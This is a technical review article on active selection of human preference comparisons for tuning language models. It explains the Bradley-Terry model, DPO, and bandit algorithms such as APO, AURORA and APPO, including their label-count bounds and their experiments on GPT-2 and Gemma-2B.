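# Active collection of human preferences for language models: do the bandit guarantees hold in real feedback pipelines?

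## How preference comparisons are collected, and what active querying changes

Active preference collection is a family of methods for choosing which questions to ask people when a developer tunes a language model on human judgments. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Training on a large body of text gives it grammar, facts and style, but does not reliably make its answers helpful or safe. Developers therefore have people compare answers and mark the better one, then adjust the model toward the kind of answers people prefer. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human judgments are expensive, theorists have studied collecting them as a problem of sequential choice, and have proved that a learner that picks its own questions needs few labels. Researchers disagree about whether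 these theorems hold in working pipelines.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is preferred. The labeler, who supplies the label, is usually a person, but in many experiments it is a program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source. The labeler preferred the second, longer answer.

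*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from such judgments to two independent papers published in 2011. According to the survey, comparisons are useful because they are much easier to give than demonstrations and the labeler need not be good at the task. For example, someone who cannot write a decent haiku can still say which of two is better.

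The standard pipeline still follows the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers after a screening test. They wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a larger set, which had about 33,000 prompts for training. Most of these responses came from the imitation-trained model. OpenAI used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labelers preferred the largest tuned model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of cases.

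Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how scores produce labels. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the labeler is predicted to prefer each with 50% probability. The predicted probability of preferring the higher-reward response is about 73% for a reward difference of 1, 88% for a difference of 2, and 98% for a difference of 4. The formula uses only differences, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. To fit the reward model, a developer searches for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. A label that agrees with a reward difference of 2 adds −log 0.88, or about 0.13, to the loss, while a label that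 contradicts it adds about 2.13.

The formula also helps estimate how noisy human labels are. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they all shared one reward function and every pair had the same reward difference, a difference of about 1.6 would produce that agreement rate under BTL. Real pairs and labelers vary, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale.

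Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to achieve a high average reward. In this setting the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each response. Developers subtract a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for moving away from the starting model, because a policy trained only to maximize reward tends to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

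Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the penalised objective: its best policy π multiplies the starting policy's probability π₀(y|x) by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

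r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels in a reward difference. Putting the rest into the BTL formula yields a loss for each comparison with winner w and loser l:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and tuning has made the winner four times as probable as before and the loser half as probable. The bracket is then log 8, about 2.08, and the policy's implied chance that the winner beats the loser is σ(0.208), or 55%, up from 50% before tuning. Minimising the loss over all comparisons tunes the policy directly, and pairs that the policy orders wrongly change it more than pairs it orders correctly.

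### The contextual dueling bandit

Neither route determines which comparisons to collect, and bandit theory addresses that choice. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins. In a contextual dueling bandit, each round also has a context, and the best action depends on it. These parts correspond to the pipeline as follows.

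| Contextual dueling bandit | Tuning pipeline |
|---|---|
| Context | Prompt |
| Action | Response |
| Duel and its outcome | Comparison |
| Link from reward difference to chance of winning | The logistic function σ of the BTL model |
| Feature vector with d coordinates | The network's internal summary of a prompt and a response |
| Unknown parameter | Weights of the reward model's last layer |
| Policy | The language model being tuned |

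This table implicitly relies on the BTL assumption, which gives each response a single score, so some response is always at least as good as every other. Without that assumption, preferences can run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and "the best response" may not exist.

The bandit setting only partly matches how language models are tuned. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a bandit learner receives labels as it learns, while developers typically tune on a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, list further obstacles they met when applying their own bandit algorithm to language models. The algorithm compares a promising action with one drawn at random from all actions, but a random string of tokens is gibberish that any labeler will reject, so the label provides no information.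 Collecting one label at a time is also very inefficient because networks train on batches. Finally, the methods for measuring a large network's uncertainty are weaker than those the proofs rely on.

### What the learner can choose

Active querying means choosing what to have labeled in the light of what the learner already knows. It can act on four decisions.

In the simplest version of the bandit, prompts arrive at random and the learner cannot choose among them. A developer with a stock of unlabeled prompts can let the learner choose. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) picks the prompt on which the current reward estimate is least certain, and Mehta and colleagues also let the learner choose the prompt.

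Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, a good pair to compare consists of two responses with nearly equal rewards but very different feature vectors. The statistical information in a label grows with the distance between the feature vectors and is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a near-tie, about 0.105 at a reward difference of 2, and about 0.018 at a difference of 4. With equal feature distances, one near-tie therefore provides about as much information as 14 comparisons at a reward difference of 4.

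*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that decides whether to request each preference label. Prompts arrive at random, and the learner does not request a label when its uncertainty about which of two responses the annotator will prefer is below a threshold.

Active querying can choose the labeler as well as the comparison, which matters because labelers differ in how closely their answers track the reward. A common model multiplies the difference in reward between two responses by a reliability factor for each labeler. At a difference of 2, a labeler with factor 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, and a labeler with factor 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) let the factor vary by subject, since the same person may be reliable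 on economics but not on music. They choose the comparison and the labeler together, while the earlier methods they review chose only one or the other. According to *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), standard RLHF systems don't let the learner choose who answers.

Active querying is judged against a random baseline that draws prompts and pairs uniformly from the same pool, with the same labeling budget. Das and colleagues write that most practical pipelines pick their prompts uniformly, but the pool may already have been filtered. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and capped each user at 200, so a random draw from their pool already had some of the variety that an active method would look for. The "uniform learner" in the theory of Das and colleagues differs slightly from the random baseline, because it draws prompts at random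 but can use any rule to pick the two responses.

### Three measures of success

The suboptimality gap is how much true reward the learned policy loses against the best available response. Das and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues both take it at the worst prompt:

gap = max over prompts x of [ reward of the best response to x − reward of the policy's response to x ].

This standard is severe. A policy that answers 9,999 prompts perfectly and loses 2 points of reward on one more has a gap of 2, although its average loss is 0.0002. The term can mislead, because Ji and colleagues use "minimal sub-optimality gap" for the smallest nonzero difference between the best response and any other. That number measures how hard the problem is and does not depend on the learner.

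Regret is the total reward lost over all rounds of learning. Definitions differ on which option's loss counts in a duel. In the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, strong regret counts the loss from the worse of the two options, and weak regret counts the loss from the better one. Ji and colleagues count only the loss from one designated response. Regret is a natural measure when the labelers are live users who have to put up with poor answers, but less so when they are contractors paid to read them.

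Query complexity is the number of labels an algorithm needs to reach its guarantee.

A bound on regret does not bound the number of labels, or the reverse. When its threshold is zero, the algorithm of Ji and colleagues requests a label in every round, so over T rounds its regret bound grows like √T while its number of labels grows like T. Running it for four times as many rounds therefore about doubles the regret bound and quadruples the number of labels. A learner that never requests a label uses none, but its regret keeps growing.

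The quality of the final policy is a separate matter. For ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a numerical payoff, *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the smaller the upper bound on cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on the loss of the final recommendation. A learner that keeps its regret low must mostly repeat actions that already look good, so it learns little about the others. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the relation as final loss ≥ e^(−C × regret), for some constant C. If regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds n, the final loss can shrink no faster than a power of n, whereas trying every action equally often makes it shrink exponentially. Uniform sampling is therefore a serious alternative, at least in this simpler setting, when there are many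 rounds and only the final choice counts.

If prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution, a policy drawn at random from those the learner used has an expected loss of regret divided by T on an average prompt. Low regret therefore limits the average loss, but it does not bound the loss on the worst prompt. Bounds on the suboptimality gap can be converted into label counts. The bounds of Das and colleagues and of Mehta and colleagues shrink roughly as 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed gap takes about four times as many labels. These bounds do not limit how bad the responses shown to labelers may be during collection.

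### What is in dispute

All three measures belong to a mathematical model in which every label costs the same and results are judged by the reward function. A real pipeline involves paying people, and its owners judge it by the tuned model. The InstructGPT project shows how much the two can differ. A labeler who ranked nine responses produced 36 comparisons in one task, which would count as 36 labels under a theorem written for separate queries. But these comparisons overlapped so much that shuffling them into a single dataset made the reward model overfit in one pass. The team also paid for screening, training and written instructions, which a label count leaves out. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, the team measured success by how often people preferred the tuned model's answers across new prompts, rather than on the worst prompt.

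There are three main views on how useful the theorems are under these conditions. The first, which Das and colleagues defend, is that active querying saves labels that would be wasted by drawing prompts at random. The second is that random sampling from a decent pool is hard to beat, and that the gains from active querying are too small or too unreliable to justify the added complexity. The third is that the guarantees cover the wrong quantity, so even an algorithm that meets its guarantee may not produce a better model. The views differ on four points: whether the bounds are small enough to be informative at the size of a language model; whether people answer as the BTL model assumes; whether a simulated labeler, the program that supplies the labels in many experiments, can replace a person; and whether an annotation operation can choose each question based on earlier answers.

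## What the bandit theorems prove

Nearly all of the theorems share one assumption about rewards. Every prompt x and response y has a known feature vector φ(x, y) with d coordinates, and the reward is the dot product of that vector with an unknown parameter vector θ*. Das and colleagues suggest using a pretrained language model without its last layer to compute the features. If z is the feature difference of a pair, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), the BTL model becomes

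P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(z · θ*).

The same θ* applies to every prompt, so a label on a cooking question also helps predict which answer people prefer on a tax law question, to the extent that the feature differences point in similar directions. A learner that has estimated the d coordinates of θ* well can rank responses to prompts that nobody has labeled. The number of labels that most of these theorems require therefore depends on d and hardly at all on the number of prompts.

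### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues call their algorithm Active Preference Optimization (APO). It has a pool of prompts, each with several candidate responses, and a budget of T labels. In every round it does the following:

1. Find the parameter vector θ̂ that makes the labels so far most probable, among vectors of length at most S.
2. Compute the information matrix H = λI + Σ σ′(z_s · θ̂) z_s z_sᵀ, where the sum runs over the pairs labeled so far, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant.
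3. For every prompt and every pair of responses to it, compute the uncertainty b = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).
4. Request a label for the prompt and pair with the largest b.

After collecting the last label, APO averages the estimates θ̂ from all rounds and answers each prompt with the response that scores highest under the average.

The factor σ′, the slope of the logistic function, equals p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, so near-ties add the most to H. H accumulates the information from the labels about each direction of feature space, and b is roughly the standard error of a pair's estimated reward difference.

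A two-dimensional example shows how APO chooses a pair. It leaves out the slopes for now and sets λ to 1, so H starts as the identity matrix. If the learner already has nine labels on pairs with z = (1, 0), whose responses differ only in the first feature, H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. Another pair with z = (1, 0) then has b = √(1/10), or about 0.32, while a pair with z = (0, 1) has b = 1. APO queries the pair that differs in the second feature, and would do so even if the other pair were twice as far apart, because z = (2, 0) gives b of only 0.63. The query raises the second diagonal entry to 2 and lowers b for z = (0, 1) to 0.71. This is still larger than the 0.32 for z = (1, 0), so APO keeps querying pairs that differ in the second feature until b is equal in the two directions.

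The slopes change these numbers. If the nine labels came from near-ties, each adds 0.25 instead of 1, and b along the first axis is 0.55. If they came from pairs with an estimated reward difference of 4, each adds only 0.018 and b is still 0.93, so the learner has learned almost nothing from these nearly certain answers.

APO accounts for this only after it has chosen a pair. The information in a new label is proportional to σ′ times b², but APO ranks candidate pairs by b alone, so it does not favor near-ties. It can choose a pair whose outcome is almost certain, learn little from the label, and choose the same pair again because b has barely changed.

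For their experiments, Das and colleagues use a version of APO that leaves the slopes out of H, because the simpler matrix takes less computation to update, and they note that the proof still holds. Without the slopes, b depends only on the features of the pairs already queried. As long as the features stay fixed, the answers don't affect the next question, so a developer could list all the questions in order before collecting any labels. The guarantee for this version comes from spreading labels over feature space, not from adapting to people's answers.

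### Why the gap shrinks

The theorem requires feature vectors of length at most 1, a true parameter of length at most S, and labels that follow the BTL model exactly. It also involves the non-linearity constant κ, defined as the largest possible value of 1/σ′ over all prompts, pairs and admissible parameters. If no reward difference can exceed 4, κ is about 57, and each further unit multiplies it by about 2.7. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap after T labels satisfies

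gap ≤ C · S^(3/2) · d · √(κ/T),

where C is a constant and I have left out logarithmic factors.

 Doubling d therefore quadruples the number of labels needed for the same guaranteed gap.

The proof begins with a confidence set, an ellipsoid that, with high probability, contains the error θ* − θ̂ in every round at once. H determines its shape, which is narrow in directions where informative labels have accumulated and wide elsewhere. Earlier work on logistic bandits had established such an ellipsoid with the logistic function's slopes evaluated at the true θ*, which the learner doesn't know. Das and colleagues show that the slopes can be evaluated at θ̂ instead, because the function's slope cannot change abruptly. For any pair, the error in the estimated reward difference is then at most b times the ellipsoid's radius, which grows like S^(3/2)√d.

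For any prompt, let y* be the best response, ŷ the final policy's choice, and z the features of y* minus those of ŷ. The loss is z · θ*. Under the averaged estimate, ŷ scores at least as high as y*, so the estimated value of z · θ* is zero or negative, and the loss is at most the estimation error for this pair. That error is at most the radius times the pair's b, averaged over the rounds.

APO greedily queried the candidate with the largest b in every round. The pair (y*, ŷ) was always a candidate, so its b was never larger than that of the queried pair. This holds for every prompt, including the worst one, even though the learner never identifies that prompt. The inequality is not guaranteed for a learner that draws prompts at random, and Das and colleagues construct a case in which that learner's gap stays constant.

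The last step is to show that the queried pairs cannot stay uncertain for long. In one dimension, b² after n labels is about 1/n, so its sum over T rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, grows only like log T. With d dimensions the learner can repeat this process once per direction, so the sum of b² is at most about 2d log T, a bound known as the elliptic potential lemma. It implies that the average b over T rounds is at most about √(2d log T / T). The slopes add a factor of √κ, because in the worst case they reduce a label's contribution to 1/κ of what it would otherwise be. Multiplying by the radius gives the theorem.

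The proof treats every label as if it were only as informative as the least informative one. Das and colleagues believe that the √κ factor is nevertheless unavoidable when the loss is measured in reward, though they do not prove it. Theorems on logistic bandits that nearly remove κ measure the loss in winning probability, where a large reward difference counts for less.

### Comparing against a random response

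APO improves on AE-Borda, an algorithm by Mehta and colleagues that turns comparisons into a simpler regression problem. The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a response drawn at random from all candidates. To estimate this score, AE-Borda compares a chosen response with a random one and records whether the chosen response won. It then fits a smooth function to the results by kernel ridge regression, which also gives an error bar for each prediction.

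The error bars give every response an optimistic and a pessimistic score. AE-Borda picks the prompt with the largest gap between the highest optimistic score and the highest pessimistic score, then tests the response with the highest optimistic score there. For each prompt, its final output is the response with the highest pessimistic score from any round. Unlike APO, AE-Borda directs labels toward responses that might be the best, so it should compare two poor responses less often.

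Under the BTL model, a higher reward always means a higher Borda score, so the response with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward. Das and colleagues describe AE-Borda as competing with a weaker winner, the response with the highest Borda score, but under BTL this is also the best response by reward. Mehta and colleagues define their gap as the true reward lost against the best response.

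A second, stronger objection is that the proof requires both the reward and the Borda score to be smooth functions of the same kind, with a bound on each. Borda scores are generally not linear in the features, even when rewards are. Suppose three responses have rewards of 4, 1 and 0. Their Borda scores are about 0.81, 0.43 and 0.26. The order is the same, but the gap between the top two responses is three times the gap between the bottom two in reward, and only about 2.3 times in Borda score. Das and colleagues note that the assumption holds automatically when every prompt-response combination has its own coordinate, but d then equals the number of combinations and the bound becomes useless. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than the usual one. They checked it numerically on randomly drawn reward functions and found that the Borda function almost always had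 a smaller norm than the reward function. The norm is the quantity the proof needs to bound.

For linear functions, their gap shrinks like L₁ · d · log T / √T, where L₁ limits how far the Borda scale can compress a reward difference. This matches APO's dependence on d and T, but according to Das and colleagues, the dependence on non-linearity is worse, κ instead of √κ.

### Plans fixed in advance

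Optimal design, the statistical study of how to choose informative measurements, long predates language models. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply it to prompts with several candidate answers. Before collecting any labels, their method computes what share of the budget each prompt should receive, choosing the shares that maximize the determinant of the information matrix. A generalization of a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the same shares also minimize the largest prediction variance over all prompts. The theorem also guarantees an optimal plan that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 prompts, where d is the number of features. With ten features, 55 prompts are enough, however large the pool. After n queries, the squared prediction error at the worst prompt is of order d²/n, so the error itself shrinks like d/√n. This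 is APO's rate without κ, and the two are similar because each query by the simplified APO is the one that raises the determinant most. Mukherjee and colleagues prove this bound for numerical ratings of each answer and extend the method to rankings. A plan fixed in advance suits an operation that sends out all its questions together, but it cannot adjust when some comparisons turn out to be near-ties. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid and colleagues, 2024) also uses optimal design, and according to Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, it treats the task as one of identifying the best option.

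### Deciding whether to ask

Both APO and optimal design need a pool to search. When prompts arrive one at a time, the learner can save labels only by not requesting them for some prompts. Ji and colleagues' algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), uses a threshold Γ to decide which prompts to skip.

For each prompt, APPO draws one response at random as a reference. For every other response, it computes an optimistic estimate of the reward advantage over the reference by adding β · b to the fitted advantage. β is large enough that this estimate almost never falls below the true advantage. APPO then selects the response with the highest estimate. If b for this response and the reference is at most Γ, APPO uses the pair without requesting a label and learns nothing from the round. Otherwise, it replaces the selected response with a new one drawn from its current policy, requests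 a label for the new pair, and shifts the policy toward responses with high optimistic estimates.

Whether skipping is safe depends on Δ, the smallest nonzero reward difference between the best response and any other, taken over all prompts. The optimistic estimate exceeds the true advantage by at most 2βb, and so by at most 2βΓ in a skipped round. Ji and colleagues set Γ so that 2βΓ is less than Δ. If APPO picked an inferior response in a skipped round, that response's true advantage would be at least Δ below the best response's, so even its optimistic estimate would be lower than the best response's. APPO would then have picked the best response instead, so skipped rounds add no regret.

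The elliptic potential lemma limits the sum of b² over the labeled rounds to at most order d, ignoring logarithms. APPO requests a label only when b exceeds Γ, so it requests at most about d/Γ² labels. Since β grows like √d, Γ must be of order Δ/√d, which makes the bound about d²/Δ². The regret in the labeled rounds adds up to about d²/Δ. Neither figure grows with the number of prompts. If d is 10 and Δ is 0.5, for example, d²/Δ² is 400.

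These expressions treat κ as a constant. In the lemmas behind the theorem, β is also proportional to κ, so Γ has to shrink by the same factor. Including this dependence on κ multiplies the label count by κ².

The dependence on Δ is a more serious limitation. A single prompt whose second-best response is almost as good as its best sets the threshold for all the others. Exact ties do no harm, but a response that is 0.05 worse than the best raises the figure from 400 to 40,000. APPO also needs to know Δ beforehand. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial can use up more labels.

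An earlier algorithm, AURORA, avoids this requirement. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*. AURORA tracks every preference function consistent with the labels so far. For each new prompt, it finds the best response under each function and treats these responses as candidates. If every function has the same best response, AURORA uses it without requesting a label. Otherwise, it requests a comparison between two candidates. At first it draws the two uniformly. Once its running estimate of regret passes a limit of order √T, it mostly draws candidates with low estimated loss, and the probability of drawing any other candidate falls as its estimated loss rises.

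With A responses per prompt, AURORA's label count is at most of order

min{ T, A³ β³ D² / Δ² },

and its regret is at most the smaller of √(ATβ) and A²β²D/Δ. Here D is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a new prompt can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones, and β is a confidence parameter unrelated to APPO's. Ji and colleagues put AURORA's label count at A³d²/Δ² and claim an improvement by a factor of A³. Their comparison leaves β out. For linear rewards β grows like d, as Sekhari and colleagues state, and D is also about d, so the count is closer to A³d⁵/Δ². On paper APPO's advantage is thus even larger than its developers claim, although a comparison of two upper bounds doesn't establish which algorithm would ask fewer questions in practice.

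AURORA's guarantees are stronger in other respects. Its bounds hold even when an adversary chooses the order of prompts, while APPO assumes random draws from a fixed distribution. Its regret counts both responses in a pair, and the preference function need not be linear. But Sekhari and colleagues restrict reward differences to at most 1. Under the BTL model, this keeps κ near 5 and means the better response never wins more than 73% of the time.

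Sekhari and colleagues also show that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order √(AT) needs at least about A/Δ² labels on some problem, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on Δ. Their analysis allows for a few prompts with smaller gaps. If n prompts have a gap below some chosen level, the label bound for that level gains a term of n²β/A. With four responses per prompt, a β of 10 and a million prompts, only about 630 such prompts bring this term to one million, and the bound then permits a label in every round.

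Das and colleagues also give a second version of APO, which searches a pool of prompts and responses. It discards responses that can no longer be the best and drops a prompt once only one response remains. This version does not assume linear rewards, but for the linear BTL model its bound is looser than the original version's by a factor of √κ.

### Sorting every pair

APO and optimal design use only the width of a confidence interval. Zhao and Jun argue that its position matters too. In their setting, each prompt has two responses, and the learner must identify the better one for every prompt with probability at least 1 − δ. They prefer this goal to the suboptimality gap because a reward model that finds the best of three responses but misranks the other two has a gap of zero, yet would give misleading scores during tuning.

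To sort a pair, the learner only needs the sign of the reward difference. Suppose the estimate for one pair is 3, give or take 2. The interval runs from 1 to 5, so the sign is settled even though the size is not. Another pair has an estimate of 0.2, give or take 0.5, and its interval from −0.3 to 0.7 leaves the sign open. APO would query the first pair because its interval is wider. Zhao and Jun query the pair with the largest value of

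D(z) − |z · θ̂|,

where D(z) is the half-width of the interval, a multiple of b. The first pair scores −1 and the second scores 0.3, so this rule selects the second. A positive score is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it clears zero.

Zhao and Jun compare the two rules on an example with d pairs that share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. Determining the sign of that last difference takes about 1/ε² labels. Because b depends mainly on how often the learner has asked about a pair, APO's rule spreads its labels almost evenly, and every pair receives about as many as the hardest one needs, for a total of order d/ε². The new rule stops asking about each easy pair once its interval excludes zero, which reduces the total to order d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs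 and an ε of 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

Much of that saving depends on the goal. APO's even spread orders the 99 easy pairs after a modest number of labels each, about d in total up to constants and logarithmic factors. The suboptimality gap is then at most 0.1, because getting the last pair wrong lowers the reward by that much. The rest of the 10,000 labels go toward ordering that last pair. Whether that is worth the extra labels depends on how the reward model will be used, and the two measures of success give different answers.

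Zhao and Jun prove their general bound for a separate algorithm that works in rounds, not for this greedy rule. After a warm-up, each round divides a batch of labels among the pairs according to the current estimates, fits the model, and drops pairs whose estimated difference exceeds a cutoff that halves each round. When no pairs are left, the algorithm asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final reward model to the new answers. The repetition is necessary because the confidence interval in the proof holds only for questions chosen without regard to the answers used in the fit. It also doubles the number of labels used in these rounds.

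The main term in the label count is a number ρ*, which measures how hard the collection of pairs is to sort. For a given division of the budget, the hardest pair to sort is the one with the largest ratio of variance to squared true reward difference. ρ* is the smallest value this largest ratio can take across all divisions of the budget. In the example with 100 pairs, ρ* is about 900, of which the 99 easy pairs contribute roughly 500 and the near-tie 400.

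Zhao and Jun also derive a lower bound that applies to every algorithm with the same goal. ρ* is at most 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound if no reward difference exceeds 2, and at most about 7 times that quantity if differences can reach 4. This term therefore cannot be improved much when reward differences are modest.

The full bound also contains other terms, however. The warm-up alone takes on the order of d² labels, multiplied by a factor that grows with the largest reward difference, and it requires a known limit on that difference. With d at 100, d² is 10,000, which is as many labels as the even spread was supposed to waste. In this example, ρ* exceeds d² only when ε is below about 0.02. The theorem is therefore most informative about problems where a few very close pairs account for most of the labels needed.

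### The bounds side by side

The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors. Unless the table notes otherwise, rewards are linear in known features.

| Algorithm | What it chooses | What is bounded | Rate | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO (Das and colleagues) | Prompt and both responses | Suboptimality gap at the worst prompt | d√(κ/T), times S^(3/2) | BTL labels; parameter of length at most S |
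| AE-Borda (Mehta and colleagues) | Prompt and one response; the other is random | Suboptimality gap at the worst prompt | L₁d/√T in the linear case | Reward and Borda score both smooth functions of the same kind |
| Optimal design (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Each prompt's share of the budget, before labeling | Squared prediction error at the worst prompt | d²/n | Numerical ratings, for this bound |
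| APPO (Ji and colleagues) | Whether to request a label, and one response | Regret of that response; number of labels | d²/Δ; d²/Δ², with κ held constant | Random prompts; Δ positive and known |
| AURORA (Sekhari and colleagues) | Whether to request a label, and both responses | Regret of both responses; number of labels | min{√(ATβ), A²β²D/Δ}; min{T, A³β³D²/Δ²} | Preferences without cycles, not necessarily linear; differences of at most 1; Δ may be unknown |
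| Round-based design (Zhao and Jun) | How to divide each batch among pairs | Labels needed to sort every pair | ρ* plus terms of order d² that also grow with κ | No exact ties; known limit on reward differences |
| Greedy rule (Zhao and Jun) | The next pair | Labels needed to sort every pair, in one example | d + 1/ε² | Pairs that share no features |

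## The case that active querying saves labels

A developer who draws prompts at random uses most of the labels on common kinds of prompt. After a few hundred labels, another of the same kind mostly confirms what the reward model already predicts, while rare kinds may get no labels. If one prompt in 10,000 is about drug interactions, a random draw of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none. A learner that tracks its uncertainty can shift labels from the common prompts to the rare ones, and supporters of active querying expect much of the saving to come from this shift.

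Das and colleagues prove that the waste can be severe. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. At every prompt but one, the feature difference z between the better and the worse response is (1, 0). At the odd prompt it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameter θ* is α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is higher by α/2 at every prompt. A learner that draws T prompts at random, with T much smaller than N, will probably miss the odd one. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), so the labeler picks the better response with probability 1 − 1/N, and the labels will probably all agree. The best-fitting parameter of length at most α is then (α, 0). It ranks the responses correctly at the common prompts, but at the odd prompt it predicts a reward difference of −α/2. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the policy therefore picks the worse response there and loses α/2 in reward.

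With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this failure has a probability of at least 98% and lowers the reward by about 9.2 points. APO selects the odd prompt by its second query. Both feature differences have length 1, so the uncertainty b starts equal for the common and odd prompts. If the first label goes to a common prompt, b in the simplified version (with λ = 1) drops to 0.71 for the common prompts but only to 0.94 for the odd one, so APO selects the odd one next. If both labels are correct, the best-fitting parameter is θ*.

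The example is extreme, though. The loss falls on one prompt in 10,000, so the average loss over the pool is below 0.001. The large rewards also raise κ to about 10⁸, so APO's bound exceeds any possible loss unless the budget is far larger than the pool. The example therefore supports APO's selection rule more than it supports the theorem.

### From the theorem to the code

For their experiments, Das and colleagues wrote a practical version of APO that differs from the one in the theorem at almost every step.

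| Step | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One label per round; b recomputed after each | A batch of the pairs with the largest b; b recomputed between batches |
| Matrix behind b | Each labeled pair weighted by the logistic slope | No weights |
| Candidates | Every pair of responses to every prompt | A stored list of pairs |
| Estimate in each round | Exact best fit among parameters of length at most S | Gradient steps on the labels so far |
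| Final estimate | Average over all rounds | The last one |
| Final policy | The response with the highest estimated reward | A language model tuned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drift |

Das and colleagues defend only the change of matrix, which they say leaves the proof intact. Batching causes a separate problem, because near-duplicates all have the same large b and can fill a batch together. Suppose a learner has nine labels on pairs with z = (1, 0) and none on pairs with z = (0, 1). The next batch of ten may consist entirely of the second kind, because the learner recomputes b only after the batch. If it recomputed b after each label, b for these pairs would fall from 1 to 0.32 by the tenth label, no higher than for the first kind.

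The stored list and the final policy matter more for the guarantee. The proof assumes that the learner can always query the pair made up of the best response and the policy's own choice. A tuned language model writes responses that were never on the list, so this step fails. The experiments can still show that APO's way of choosing pairs is useful, but they do not test the bound.

### Film reviews and dialogues

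In the first experiment, Das and colleagues tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive continuations of film reviews. APO and a random baseline each selected from a pool of 5,000 pairs, and a sentiment classifier labeled the more positive text in each selected pair as preferred. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose (250 labels) ordered held-out pairs more accurately than one trained on a random 40% (2,000 labels).

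This eightfold saving is for the reward model. To compare tuned policies, Das and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to tune GPT-2 against two reward models: APO's at 10% of the pool and the random baseline's best, which used 40%. They scored the results with the classifier, and the APO policy won 60% of the comparisons with a quarter of the labels. APO also did better than a DPO version of Mehta and colleagues' algorithm when they compared each with GPT-2 before preference tuning.

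Positive sentiment is unusually easy to learn. A single direction in feature space may capture most of it, and this labeler never makes a mistake, so a few well-separated pairs can provide much of the information needed.

The second experiment used Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Das and colleagues scored the stored responses with a reward model based on Mistral-7B and sorted about 17,300 pairs by reward difference. From these they built a training set of 8,000:

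| Reward difference | Share of the sorted pairs | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 43% | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | 38% | 31% |
| Above 3 | 19% | 12.5% |

They added near-ties to the set to make careful selection matter, and they expected random sampling to do worse as a result. The margin over random selection is therefore probably larger than it would have been on the original mix.

Querying near-ties can waste labels because many near-ties in real data are pairs of similar responses, whose feature vectors are close together. A label on such a pair reveals little, even though the BTL model makes near-ties the most informative pairs at a given feature distance. The version of APO in these experiments selects pairs only by feature distance, so it would tend to skip these similar pairs.

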